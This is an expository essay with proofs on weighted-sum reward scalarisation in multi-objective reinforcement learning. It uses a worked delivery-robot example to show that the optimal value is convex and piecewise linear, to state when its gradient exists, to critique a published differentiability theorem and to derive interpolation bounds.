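# Weighted sums of reward objectives and how the optimal value depends on the weights

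## The setting: several objectives, one weighted reward, and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Most real tasks have several objectives. A self-driving car should arrive soon without frightening its passengers or hitting anyone, and a chatbot's answers should be both correct and safe. Designers usually score each objective separately, multiply each score by a number called its objective weight, and add the results. This way of combining several rewards into one is called linear scalarisation.

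Combining objectives in a weighted sum is routine. Kusari and How (2019), in *Predicting optimal value functions by interpolating reward functions*, call it the easiest way to handle several objectives. Their example is a car that has to balance travel time, comfort and safety. *SAW* (2026), a paper on training large language models with several rewards, presents the same weighted sum as the training signal and describes fixing the weights in advance as standard practice.

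Somebody has to pick the weights, and the trained agent depends on that choice. Kusari and How point out that changing the weights ordinarily means retraining the agent, which is slow. It would help to know beforehand how the best achievable result changes with the weights, and what we can infer from a few trained agents about untried weights. A less technical question is whose preferences the weights record.

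### Markov decision processes, policies and returns

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it using several components, which we can illustrate with a delivery robot on a busy pavement. The model has a set of states (where the robot is, what it carries, who is nearby) and a set of actions (speed up, wait, go round). After each action, the robot receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there, which is called the Markov property. The model also includes a probability distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1.

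A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state. It may also use the whole history of the run or choose actions at random. Grand-Clément remarks that randomised policies can be awkward to explain to practitioners, for instance when the actions are medical treatments. With a single reward, neither history nor randomness is needed, because some policy that always takes the same action in the same state does at least as well as any other. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) restates this classical theorem.

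The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t, so that later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the robot earns a reward of 1 at each of the first three steps and nothing afterwards, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Two runs of the same policy can have different returns by chance. The value of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the runs it might produce.

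### From one reward to several

With several objectives, the reward at each step becomes a reward vector, a list with one number per objective. A step on which the robot hands over a parcel but brushes past somebody might earn (1, 0), where the first number is for the parcel and the second is for comfort. A policy's value vector gives its expected discounted total on each objective. Policies no longer have a complete ranking, because one may have a higher total on parcels but a lower total on comfort than another. As Roijers and colleagues stress, the model then doesn't determine which is better.

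A weighted sum restores the ranking. Write rₜ for the reward vector at step t and w for the list of objective weights, and let w · rₜ mean "multiply the matching entries and add". Then, with E for the average over runs and Σ for the sum over steps,

w · E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] = E[ Σ γᵗ (w · rₜ) ]

because multiplication by fixed numbers passes through both sums and averages. The left side is the weighted sum of the returns on the separate objectives. The right side is the return of a single reward, w · rₜ. So weighting the totals at the end and weighting the rewards at every step come to the same thing. For any fixed w, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with one reward, and the standard learning algorithms apply to it.

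The line holds only if all the objectives share the same transition probabilities. Grand-Clément also treats the case where they differ, as when a planner has two rival models of the same street and wants to do well on average across both. Finding the best policy is then NP-hard, so no known method solves every such problem quickly.

The objectives must share a discount factor too. Suppose the designer discounts parcels at 0.9 a step and comfort at 0.99. Weights that start equal shift to about 0.28 on parcels and 0.72 on comfort by step ten, and they keep shifting, so no fixed w gives a single reward that reproduces the sum. Pitis (2023) proves a general version in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Given axioms about reasonable ways to combine objectives, the combined reward must depend on more than the present state and action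 when discount factors may vary.

Where the conditions hold, the optimal value V*(w) is the largest weighted sum of returns that any policy achieves at objective weights w:

V*(w) = the maximum, over all policies π, of w · V(π)

Here V(π) is the value vector of policy π. The street, the robot and the starting point stay fixed, and only the weights vary. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state. At least one of these is optimal for any choice of weights, so V*(w) is the largest of a finite list of numbers.

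By convention, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Requiring them to sum to 1 loses no generality, because multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy, so only the ratios between weights matter. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, give this invariance as the reason for the whole convention, but it justifies only the sum, since a positive multiplier can't make a negative weight positive. Requiring non-negative weights separately assumes that more is better on every objective, with anything to be minimized entered as a negative reward.

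### A delivery robot with four policies

The delivery robot earns one point for each parcel it delivers and one comfort point for each encounter in which it leaves a pedestrian enough room. Engineers of real robots also have to balance efficiency and comfort, which often conflict in crowd navigation, according to *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025). That paper counts any approach to within half a metre of a person, short of a collision, as a case of discomfort. *EmoBipedNav* (2025), which concerns a two-legged robot, reports that a penalty of −0.6 for entering a pedestrian's discomfort zone, instead of the −0.1 in the final reward, led to fewer discomfort events but longer trips. The paper describes the final, hand-tuned combination as "feasible and suboptimal".

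Suppose the operator of the delivery robot allows only four policies. Their value vectors are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. With two objectives, a single number w fixes the weighting, because parcels get weight w and comfort gets 1 − w. The best score in each column is in bold.

| Policy | Parcels | Comfort | Score at weight w | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 | 1 + 9w | 2.8 | 5.5 | **8.2** |
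| Balanced | 7 | 6 | 6 + w | 6.2 | **6.5** | 6.8 |
| Careful | 2 | 9 | 9 − 7w | **7.6** | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Detour | 4 | 7 | 7 − 3w | 6.4 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

At w = 0.2, Careful is best, with a value of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.6, so V*(0.2) = 7.6. Balanced is best at w = 0.5, and Fast is best at w = 0.8. Careful and Balanced tie at w = 3/8, and Balanced and Fast tie at w = 5/8. These two weights are kinks, where V* has no gradient. Detour is not best at any weight, which makes it an unsupported policy.

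Between the ties, the behaviour does not change. An operator who raises w from 0.4 to 0.6 still gets Balanced and its 7 parcels. At 0.65 the best policy is Fast, which raises parcels from 7 to 10 and lowers comfort from 6 to 1. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) warn designers about this mismatch between weights and outcomes in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They note that doubling the reward for power may not double a power system's output.

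### Why a weight needs a unit

Roijers and colleagues define a weight as the amount that one unit of value on an objective contributes to the total, so the same weight has a different effect if the unit changes. For example, if we count the robot's parcels in tens instead of singly, the robot behaves exactly as before under each policy, but the values become (1, 1) for Fast, (0.7, 6) for Balanced, (0.2, 9) for Careful and (0.4, 7) for Detour. At weights of 0.5 and 0.5, Careful now has the highest total, 4.6, while Balanced, which had the highest total when parcels were counted singly, scores 3.35.

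This is because a weight of 0.5 on a batch of ten parcels is a weight of 0.05 on each parcel, compared with 0.5 on each comfort point. Rescaled to sum to 1, these weights are 1/11 and 10/11, so a designer who chose equal weights has in effect put 1/11 on parcels. In the new units, Careful is best until the weight on parcels passes 6/7, and Fast is best only above 0.94.

The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) states that a unit on one scale does not necessarily equal a unit on another, and that analysts must not derive weights from importance alone. Its example is buying a family car. Safety is highly important, but it should carry little weight if all the cars under review are about equally safe. The guidance prescribes swing weighting, in which the people deciding judge how much the step from the worst option to the best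 matters on each criterion. For the robot, they would compare a move from 2 parcels to 10 with a move from 1 comfort point to 9, and counting parcels in tens instead of singly would not change the comparison. The judgement does depend on which options are on the list, though. Without Fast, the steps would be 2 to 7 on parcels and 6 to 9 on comfort.

A similar problem arises in language-model training. *GoLongRL* (2026) derives that a task's contribution to each training update grows with the variance of its reward. A task scored on a continuous scale can therefore dominate one scored only as right or wrong, unless the designers normalise the rewards first. Kusari and How also assume normalised rewards.

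Even after normalisation, the weights are harder to interpret when rewards rise and fall together. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that a weighted sum counts variation shared by several rewards once for each of them. If the rewards are first separated into uncorrelated components, the weights on those components are the chosen weights multiplied by the square root of the correlation matrix. For two normalised rewards with a correlation of 0.8, chosen weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become weights in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 on the components. Whether this is a distortion depends on what the designer meant by the weights, since the weights on the rewards themselves are still 0.8 and 0.2. The paper tries applying the chosen weights to the components instead, but this can do worse. In the same example, it puts weights in the ratio 7 to −2 on the two rewards, so training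 pushes the second one down. This happened in the paper's mathematics experiment, where the two rewards were nearly identical and the one with the lighter weight fell.

### Pareto-optimality

Some policies can be compared without weights. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, Balanced, at (7, 6), would dominate a policy worth (6, 5). A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other available policy dominates it. Ranked by parcels, the robot's four policies are Fast, Balanced, Detour and Careful, and ranking them by comfort reverses the order. Switching between any two therefore improves one objective and worsens the other, so all four are Pareto-optimal and this test doesn't narrow the operator's choice.

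Grand-Clément proves that if every weight is above zero, any policy that is best at those weights is Pareto-optimal, because a policy that dominated it would have a larger weighted sum. This can fail when a weight is zero. At w = 1, for example, comfort has zero weight, so a policy worth (10, 0) would tie for best with Fast, even though Fast dominates it.

### When designers keep the objectives apart

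A fixed weighting gives an ordinary single-reward problem, and some researchers see no need to keep the objectives separate. Roijers and colleagues quote the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. They answer that someone has to choose a function that combines the objectives, and then build a single-reward problem whose returns agree with it. They describe three situations in which this conversion is impossible, impractical or unwise.

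In one scenario, the weights are not yet known. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that should keep both journey times and pollution low. Economists can put a price on lost time, and pollution credits have a market price, but that price changes daily and a new plan for a large network may take too long to compute. The planner does better to compute a set of policies in advance that contains an optimal one for every price, and then pick from it each morning. Such a set is called a convex coverage set. It takes longer to compute than a single policy, but it only has to be computed once. For the robot, the set consists of Fast, Balanced and Careful, and an operator who had stored all three could find the best one for any w by comparing their weighted values.

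In another, the weights are too hard to state. A new train line might make the network more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. House prices might give an estimate of the view's value, but Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives, and a committee whose members disagree will find it harder still. They propose showing people the candidate policies and letting them choose. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for a real robot moving among people, where users find numerical weights difficult to specify or interpret. A user asks in ordinary words for more room, and language models turn the request into weights for a previously trained policy. The user no longer has to supply numbers,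 but somebody has to check that the weights match the request.

In the remaining situation, the weights are known but the combination is not linear. A mine owner may prefer a site with a little of each of two minerals, to keep clients with different interests partly satisfied, even when a site with only one mineral has the higher weighted sum at any prices. The one-line derivation fails for non-linear combinations. Suppose that the robot's score is the lower of its two totals, and ignore discounting. A step worth (3, 0) followed by a step worth (0, 3) gives totals of (3, 3) and a score of 3, but taking the lower number at each step gives 0 and 0, which sum to 0. Standard algorithms rely on adding rewards step by step, so they no longer apply directly, and the best policy may have to remember its history or act at random.

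Hayes and colleagues add cases where the agent learns the user's preferences while it learns the task, where preferences change over time, and where a user reviews the chosen policy before it runs. They object to fixing the weights early partly because they think AI engineers should not be responsible for that choice when the decision is important. An engineer who writes a single reward for a water reservoir, for example, is guessing both what the government wants and how the agent's behaviour will respond to the reward.

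## Proofs: the shape of the optimal value and when its gradient exists

For a fixed policy, the weighted sum of returns is a linear function of the weights. Under Balanced, for example, raising the weight on parcels by 0.1 without changing the weight on comfort adds 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 to the robot's score, whatever the weights were before. V*(w) is the maximum of several such linear functions, and most of what we can prove about it follows from that.

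For the delivery robot, V* has three straight pieces:

| Weight on parcels, w | Best policy | V*(w) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.375 | Careful | 9 − 7w | −7 |
| 0.375 to 0.625 | Balanced | 6 + w | 1 |
| 0.625 to 1 | Fast | 1 + 9w | 9 |

The graph starts at 9, falls to 6.375 at w = 0.375, rises slightly to 6.625 at w = 0.625, and then climbs to 10. The slope of each segment is the optimal policy's parcels minus its comfort points, because increasing the weight on parcels reduces the weight on comfort by the same amount.

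### Convexity and straight pieces

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. To prove that V* is convex, take two weightings u and w and a mixture of them, m = λu + (1 − λ)w, where λ is between 0 and 1. Let π be an optimal policy at m. Its score at m is the same mixture of its scores at u and w, and neither of those scores can exceed the best achievable there. So

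V*(m) = λ u · V(π) + (1 − λ) w · V(π) ≤ λ V*(u) + (1 − λ) V*(w)

In the example, the weight 0.5 is halfway between 0.2 and 0.8. V*(0.5) is 6.5, while the average of V*(0.2) = 7.6 and V*(0.8) = 8.2 is 7.9. Suppose the right weight is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. An operator who must choose a policy before learning the weight can average at most 6.5, by using Balanced. An operator who learns the weight first can choose Careful or Fast to suit it and average 7.9, which is 1.4 more.

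Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats the more general case in which the reward function can change in any way. Turner proves that the optimal value is piecewise linear in the reward. Another lemma, which Turner credits to unpublished work by Jacob Stavrianos, shows that the optimal value is also sublinear, meaning that multiplying the reward by a non-negative number multiplies the optimal value by the same number, and that the optimal value for the sum of two rewards is at most the sum of their optimal values.

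Both lemmas are correct, but the corollary that follows them wrongly states that the optimal value is concave, inferring this from sublinearity. Sublinearity actually implies convexity, because for two rewards R₁ and R₂, the optimal value for λR₁ + (1 − λ)R₂ is at most the sum of the optimal values for λR₁ and (1 − λ)R₂, and λ and 1 − λ can then be factored out. If V* were concave, V*(0.5) would have to be at least 7.9 in the robot example. In the same appendix, Turner also proves that learning the reward function before choosing a policy never lowers the expected value, which is the inequality for a convex function.

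In a model with finitely many states and actions, V* is the largest of finitely many linear functions, so it is also piecewise linear and continuous. In *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) prove convexity and piecewise linearity for each starting state separately. Their proof of convexity uses value iteration, which starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly corrects it using a one-step lookahead. They show that the values satisfy the convexity inequality after every round of corrections, so the values to which the algorithm converges satisfy it too.

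Piecewise linearity follows from grouping the weightings by which action is best in each state. The best actions don't change within a group, so the value there is linear in the weights. With p states and q actions there are at most q^p groups, so the value in a model with 10 states and 4 actions has at most 1,048,576 linear pieces.

The value has a different shape as a function of the discount factor. Feinberg and He (2026) note in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that this function is continuous and piecewise rational (each piece is a ratio of polynomials).

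### How fast the value can change

If a change of weights alters the reward at each step by at most ε, no policy's return can change by more than ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). The best return can't change by more than that either, because the policy that was best before the change is still available after it. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) derives the same constant, 1/(1 − γ), for optimal action values, which give the best return available after a particular first action.

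If the reward for objective i is never larger than Rᵢ in size, this gives a bound in terms of the weights:

|V*(w′) − V*(w)| ≤ ( R₁|w′₁ − w₁| + … + Rₙ|w′ₙ − wₙ| ) / (1 − γ)

A function with a bound of this kind is called Lipschitz continuous. Its graph can have corners but no jumps, and its steepness is limited.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the delivery robot can earn at most one parcel point and one comfort point per step. Moving w by 0.1 changes both weights by 0.1, so V* can change by at most (0.1 + 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 2. In the example, the largest change is 0.9, on the steepest piece. The bound is loose partly because it allows for a total of +10 on one objective and −10 on the other, whereas this robot's totals are never negative. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound would be ten times as large, so the optimal value can be much more sensitive to the weights when the agent plans further ahead.

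### The condition for a gradient

The gradient of V* gives the rate at which V* changes with each weight when the other weights stay fixed. At w = 0.5, Balanced is the only optimal policy, and it remains optimal if the weights change slightly. The gradient there is therefore Balanced's value vector, (7, 6).

In general, V* has a gradient at w exactly when all policies optimal at w have the same value vector, and the gradient is that vector. The policies may differ. If the robot could pass pedestrians on the left or on the right with the same expected totals, both policies could be optimal and V* would still have a gradient.

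The proof for a finite model starts with a small change in the weights, from w to w + td, where d is a direction and t is the size of the step. Any policy that is not optimal at w trails the best score by some gap, and a small enough step can't close it. Only the policies that are already optimal at w still compete, so for small positive t,

V*(w + td) = V*(w) + t × (the maximum of d · V(π) over the policies π that are optimal at w)

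This maximum is the directional derivative, the rate at which V* changes as the weights move from w in direction d. If all the optimal policies have the same value vector v, the rate is d · v in every direction d, so V* has gradient v at w.

Now suppose that two policies optimal at w have different value vectors, v and v′. Let d = v − v′. The rate of change of V* at w is at least d · v in direction d and at least −d · v′ in the opposite direction. The sum of these rates is at least d · (v − v′), which is the squared length of d and therefore positive. If V* had a gradient at w, the two rates would sum to zero, so V* has no gradient there.

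Requiring the weights to sum to 1 doesn't change the condition. The weights can then move in fewer directions, and two different value vectors give the same rate of change in all of them only if they differ by the same amount on every objective. But then one policy would score higher than the other, so they would not tie.

The formula for the directional derivative is a case of Danskin's theorem, published in 1966. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states the theorem for the largest value of a function over a compact set of options, which may be infinite. A set of value vectors is compact if it is closed and bounded. According to *Semi-differentiability of generalised L^∞ envelopes with applications to supremal functionals* (2026), Danskin was a US Navy researcher during the Cold War and applied the theorem to military allocation problems. The same paper warns that some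 authors, including Danskin, call a one-sided rate of change simply a "derivative", which has added to the confusion in the literature. An ordinary derivative exists only if the rates on both sides agree.

For more general functions, *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) proves that the optimal value is differentiable if all the optimal choices give the same gradient. *Continuous-Time Analysis for Minimax and Bilevel Problems* (2026) proves the converse.

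In the economics paper *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, Milgrom and Segal (2002) show that for any set of options, the usual formula for the derivative of the optimal value holds wherever that derivative exists. For V*, this means that if the gradient exists at w, it equals the value vector of any policy optimal at w. *A fully backward representation of semilinear PDEs* (2021) contains a short proof. Suppose V* has gradient g at w and an optimal policy there has value vector v. A small change h in the weights changes V* by about g · h. This change is at least v · h, because the policy is still available. Applying the same argument to −h shows that g · h is also at most v · h, so g and v are equal.

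This makes the gradient easy to measure. An operator who runs Balanced and counts 7 parcels can predict that raising the weight on parcels by 0.01, with the weight on comfort unchanged, will raise V* by 0.07. The operator doesn't have to retrain the robot or work out how its behaviour would adapt.

Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, use this fact to infer an expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour. Their algorithm adjusts the reward until the best policy for it resembles the expert's, so it must compute how the optimal action values change with each adjustment. They obtain each entry of the gradient by evaluating the current best policy on one component of the reward.

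### What happens at a kink

At w = 0.625, Balanced and Fast both score 6.625. V* has a slope of 1 just to the left and 9 just to the right, so it has no single slope at that point. Every slope from 1 to 9 is a subgradient there, meaning that a line with that slope through the kink never goes above the graph. At w = 0.375, the same is true of every slope from −7 to 1.

With any number of objectives, the value vector of an optimal policy is a subgradient, because the policy's score is never above V* at any weighting. Weighted averages of these vectors are subgradients too, and *Continuous-Time Analysis for Minimax and Bilevel Problems* uses the fact that there are no others. Each average is also the value vector of a policy that chooses at random. For example, a robot that tosses a fair coin before each run to choose between Balanced and Fast has the value vector (8.5, 3.5) and also scores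 6.625 at the kink.

Kinks take up a negligible share of the possible weightings. With two objectives, a single number between 0 and 1 sets the weighting, and kinks occur at only finitely many values of it. With three, the weightings form a triangle, and the kinks lie on finitely many line segments, which have no area. In general, two different value vectors can tie only on a slice with one dimension fewer than the set of weightings, and finitely many such slices have no volume.

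Turner similarly proves that, for almost every reward function, all the optimal policies from a given state make the same expected discounted visits to each state. This doesn't imply the same for almost every weighting, because the weighted sums of a few fixed objectives are a negligible share of all reward functions and could all be exceptions. For example, if two streets have identical rewards on every objective, the robot has two optimal routes at every weighting. This creates no kink, because the routes have the same value vector.

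A negligible share of weightings can still include the ones that designers choose. Equal weights are a common choice, and symmetric objectives tie at equal weights. Park and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions, whose reward vectors are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The first two actions tie at equal weights, where V* is also lowest. Their method searches for this lowest point because they want to maximize the lowest return among the objectives. The robot's V* is also lowest at a kink, w = 0.375.

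The optimal value changes continuously at a kink, even though the best policy switches abruptly. Between w = 0.62 and w = 0.63, the best policy changes from Balanced to Fast, while V* moves only from 6.62 to 6.67. An operator who should have chosen 0.63 but chose 0.62 gets Balanced, which scores 6.63 at the correct weight, and so loses 0.04. That loss is small only as measured by the weighted sum. If the weights were a rough guess at what the operator wanted, the sum is also a rough measure of the damage, and pedestrians would notice the difference between 6 comfort points and 1.

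*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) has an even simpler example, where the reward is c times x. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative, so its best behaviour reverses at c = 0. The optimal value has no jump there, because every policy earns zero reward when c is 0.

Xu proves that if a sequence of rewards converges, and actions optimal for those rewards also converge, then the limiting action is optimal for the limiting reward. Balanced is optimal just below w = 0.625 and Fast is optimal just above it, so both are optimal at the kink. The reverse does not hold, because an action that is optimal at a tie may stop being optimal after an arbitrarily small change in the reward.

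Xu argues that ties and near-ties are common in language models, where many answers may be about equally good, and that these ties explain several kinds of abrupt change in the models' behaviour. The mathematics shows that an exactly optimal policy can change abruptly at a tie, but not that a tie caused a particular change in a trained model, since training finds only approximately optimal policies and models can change for other reasons.

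### Raising one objective's weight

If the weight on one objective rises and the others stay fixed, the optimal return on that objective never falls. Let v be the value vector of an optimal policy before the change, and v′ the value vector of an optimal policy afterwards. The old policy was best at the old weights and the new one is best at the new weights, so

w · v ≥ w · v′ and w′ · v′ ≥ w′ · v

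Adding these and rearranging gives (w′ − w) · (v′ − v) ≥ 0. If only the weight on objective i changes, rising by δ, this becomes δ(v′ᵢ − vᵢ) ≥ 0, so v′ᵢ is at least vᵢ. The argument works however the agent breaks ties. The return doesn't have to rise, and between kinks it stays the same.

The proof also doesn't cover the other objectives, whose returns may go up or down, or cases where several weights change at once. Suppose the robot has a third objective, battery life, on which all four policies score the same. Fast is best with weights of 0.4 on parcels, 0.1 on comfort and 0.5 on battery life, but Balanced is best with weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. Deliveries drop from 10 to 7 even though the weight on parcels rises from 0.4 to 0.45, because the weight on comfort rises by more.

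Designers who keep the sum at 1 can avoid this by scaling all the other weights down by the same factor. The ratios between the weights, and therefore the best policy, are then the same as if only one weight had risen.

When an objective's weight rises, its own return and V* can move in opposite directions. Turner proves that the optimal value never falls if the reward rises in every state. Raising the weight on an objective whose rewards are never negative therefore can't lower V*. Raising the weight on a penalty lowers the reward wherever the penalty applies, so V* falls or stays the same, even if the agent responds by incurring fewer penalties.

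### Kusari and How's theorem

Kusari and How go further than the condition above and state in their Theorem 1 that V* has a gradient whenever the agent's rewards for its current action in its current state are finite. From this they conclude that the optimal value changes smoothly with the weights and that we can interpolate smoothly between policies. The theorem is false as stated, because the robot's rewards are finite but its V* has two kinks.

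Their proof compares the optimal values at two weightings, w and w′. The difference between two maxima is at most the maximum of the difference, which gives their equation 16. In the notation used here, it reads

V*(w′) − V*(w) ≤ the maximum, over all policies π, of (w′ − w) · V(π)

This step is correct. Equation 17 rewrites it in matrix form. Equation 18 then divides by the change in one weight, Δwᵢ, and has the maximum expected discounted sum of all the objectives' rewards on its right-hand side. Kusari and How call this the approximate gradient and infer from the rewards being finite that the gradient exists.

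Equation 18 has two errors, both easy to fix. First, it covers only increases in the weight, because dividing an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Second, it adds all the rewards together, which is right only if every weight changes by the same amount. For example, suppose the agent has a single policy with value vector (1, −5). If only the weight on the first objective rises, V* changes at a rate of 1, but the equation gives an upper bound of −4. The right-hand side should include only the rewards for the objective whose weight has changed.

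A more serious problem remains after these repairs. A gradient exists only if the rate of change converges to a single number as the change in the weight shrinks, and an upper bound on the rate does not show that it does. For the robot, the repaired bound on the rate for parcels is 10 at every weighting, because no policy delivers more parcels than Fast. The actual rate is 2 where Careful is best, 7 where Balanced is best and 10 where Fast is best.

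A task with one step and two actions refutes the theorem. The first action earns (1, 0) and the second earns (0, 1), so V*(w₁, w₂) = max(w₁, w₂). At equal weights, raising w₁ by a small amount δ raises V* by δ, but lowering w₁ by δ leaves V* unchanged because the agent then takes the second action. The rate of change is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so V* has no gradient there, even though every reward is 0 or 1.

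Kusari and How say in their conclusion that they consider problems with a convex Pareto front, which here means that the value vectors of the Pareto-optimal policies form a boundary with no dents. The theorem still fails under this restriction. If the agent in the one-step task may choose at random, its value vectors fill the straight segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The front is then convex, but V* is still max(w₁, w₂).

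Their Corollary 1.1 extends the theorem to action values. Since its proof inserts the same upper bound, it has the same gap.

What survives is continuity with a bounded rate of change. Swapping w and w′ in equation 16 gives a lower bound to go with the upper one:

the minimum over π of (w′ − w) · V(π) ≤ V*(w′) − V*(w) ≤ the maximum over π of (w′ − w) · V(π)

If the weight on parcels rises by δ and the weight on comfort stays fixed, the robot's V* must rise by between 2δ and 10δ. Even this weaker result requires a discount factor below 1 and a common bound on the rewards throughout the run, not just finite rewards at the current state and action. Kusari and How's definitions also allow a discount factor of 1.

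Neu and Szepesvári had already correctly pointed out that the optimal action values are not always differentiable in the reward's parameters. They prove that the action values are still Lipschitz continuous if the reward changes at a bounded rate with those parameters. Rademacher's theorem then implies that the gradient exists almost everywhere. In the finite case, V* also has a gradient at almost every weighting, so Kusari and How's formula-free claim fails only at the kinks. Their accurate interpolation in small simulated worlds doesn't contradict this, since nearby samples can closely approximate a continuous function even if it has kinks. Their claim about policies is harder to defend, because the best policy can change discontinuously with the weights.

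### When a continuous range of policies removes the kinks

The shape of V* depends on the attainable set, which contains the value vectors of all available policies. With two objectives, we can plot this set with parcels on one axis and comfort on the other. Points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, whose tilt depends on the weights. If we slide this line outwards, the last points of the set it touches are the optimal value vectors. V* has a gradient at those weights if the line touches the set at a single point, and a kink if it touches along a flat edge, where several value vectors tie.

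At a corner of the attainable set, the line can tilt a little and still touch the same point. That point, such as Balanced, is therefore best over a range of weights, and V* is straight over that range. A flat edge of the set produces a kink in V*.

Choosing at random between a finite number of policies doesn't remove the kinks. A robot that mixes Balanced and Fast can reach every point between (7, 6) and (10, 1), but these points form a flat edge. In any model with finitely many states and actions, the attainable set has flat faces even if we include every randomised policy, so V* has kinks unless a single value vector is best at every weighting.

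Kinks can disappear if the agent has a continuous range of actions. Suppose the robot can travel at any speed s between 0 and 1, delivering 10s parcels and earning 10√(1 − s²) comfort points. Its value vectors form a quarter circle, which has no flat edges. The optimal value is 10√(w² + (1 − w)²), which has a gradient at every weighting. As w rises from 0.5 to 0.6, parcels rise gradually from 7.1 to 8.3 and comfort falls from 7.1 to 5.5.

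However, the trade-off has to curve outwards for the best speed to change gradually with w. If the robot earned 10(1 − s) comfort points instead, the value vectors would lie on a straight line. V* would be 10 times the larger of w and 1 − w, and the best speed would jump from 0 to 1 at w = 0.5, even though every speed in between was available. The best speed would also jump if the curve bent inwards.

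A bonus for choosing at random can smooth out the kinks without adding any actions. Park and colleagues prove that with such a bonus, the value in a finite model is continuously differentiable in the weights, so its gradient exists everywhere and has no jumps.

### Kinks at different starting states

So far, the robot has always started in the same place, but each starting state has its own optimal value, and the kinks can be at different weights. Suppose that Balanced and Fast are the only two options and that the robot may start in a crowded street or a quiet one. Balanced is worth (7, 6) from either street, while Fast is worth (10, 1) from the crowded street and (10, 5) from the quiet one. The two options tie at w = 0.625 in the crowded street and at w = 0.25 in the quiet one. At w = 0.4, the best policy is to use Fast from the quiet street and Balanced from the crowded one.

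If each start is equally likely, the average optimal value has kinks at both weights. The kinks can't cancel, because the slope of a convex function always increases at a kink. Averaging makes each kink smaller, though. The slope in the crowded street increases by 8 at w = 0.625, but the slope of the average increases by 4.

With infinitely many starting states, the kinks can disappear from the average. In one example, each starting state has a number s, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two actions worth (1, 0) and (s, s). The optimal value from that state is the larger of w and s, with a kink at w = s. The average over all starting states is (1 + w²)/2, which is smooth. The kinks still matter for predictions like those of Kusari and How, who estimate the value of each state separately.

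## Proofs: what solved weightings tell us about unsolved ones

Suppose the operator of the delivery robot has trained it at only two weightings, w = 0 and w = 1, and wants to know the best value possible at w = 0.5. The best policy at w = 0 is Careful, with a value of 9, and the best at w = 1 is Fast, with a value of 10. Because V* is convex, its value at w = 0.5 is at most 9.5, the height of the straight line between these two values. It is at least 5.5, because the operator could still use Careful or Fast, and both score 5.5 there. The true value is 6.5, which Balanced achieves.

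Value interpolation means estimating V* at an unsolved weighting from solved ones. Averaging the network parameters of two trained agents is a different operation, and these bounds don't apply to it.

### Upper and lower bounds

Both bounds work with any number of solved weightings. For the upper bound, we write the new weighting as a mixture of solved ones and take the same mixture of their optimal values. With two objectives, mixing the nearest solved weighting on each side gives the lowest bound. With more objectives, many mixtures may give the same weighting, and a linear program finds the one with the lowest bound. For the lower bound, we take the dot product of each stored value vector with the new weights and use the highest result. Neither calculation requires more training.

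If the operator now solves w = 0.5 and finds Balanced, the line from 6.5 at w = 0.5 to 10 at w = 1 gives an upper bound of 8.25 at w = 0.75. Fast scores 7.75 there, so V*(0.75) lies between 7.75 and 8.25, and its actual value is 7.75.

Linear interpolation therefore never underestimates V*. Linear extrapolation outside the solved range never overestimates it, because a convex function never falls below the extension of a line through two of its points. For example, the line through the robot's values at w = 0.2 and w = 0.5 reaches 5.4 at w = 0.8, but the true value is 8.2.

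An interpolated value may not be achievable by any policy. No policy delivers more than 10 parcels or earns more than 9 comfort points, so a policy would need both maxima at once to score 9.5 at equal weights. Interpolation is exact only when a single policy is optimal at both ends of the interval. Solving one weighting strictly between the ends can confirm this. If V* lies on the straight line there, it lies on the line across the whole interval, because V* is convex.

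The upper bound also assumes that training found the true optimum. If training may have fallen short by up to ε, the upper bound must rise by ε. For large neural networks, ε is usually unknown. The lower bound holds no matter how bad the stored policies are, as long as the operator has measured their returns accurately.

Storing the value vectors as well as the values can tighten the lower bound. An operator who had recorded only the values 9, 6.5 and 10 could still get the upper bound of 8.25 at w = 0.75, but the best lower bound would be 5.25, found by extending the line through the first two values. Knowing that Fast earns (10, 1) raises the lower bound to 7.75.

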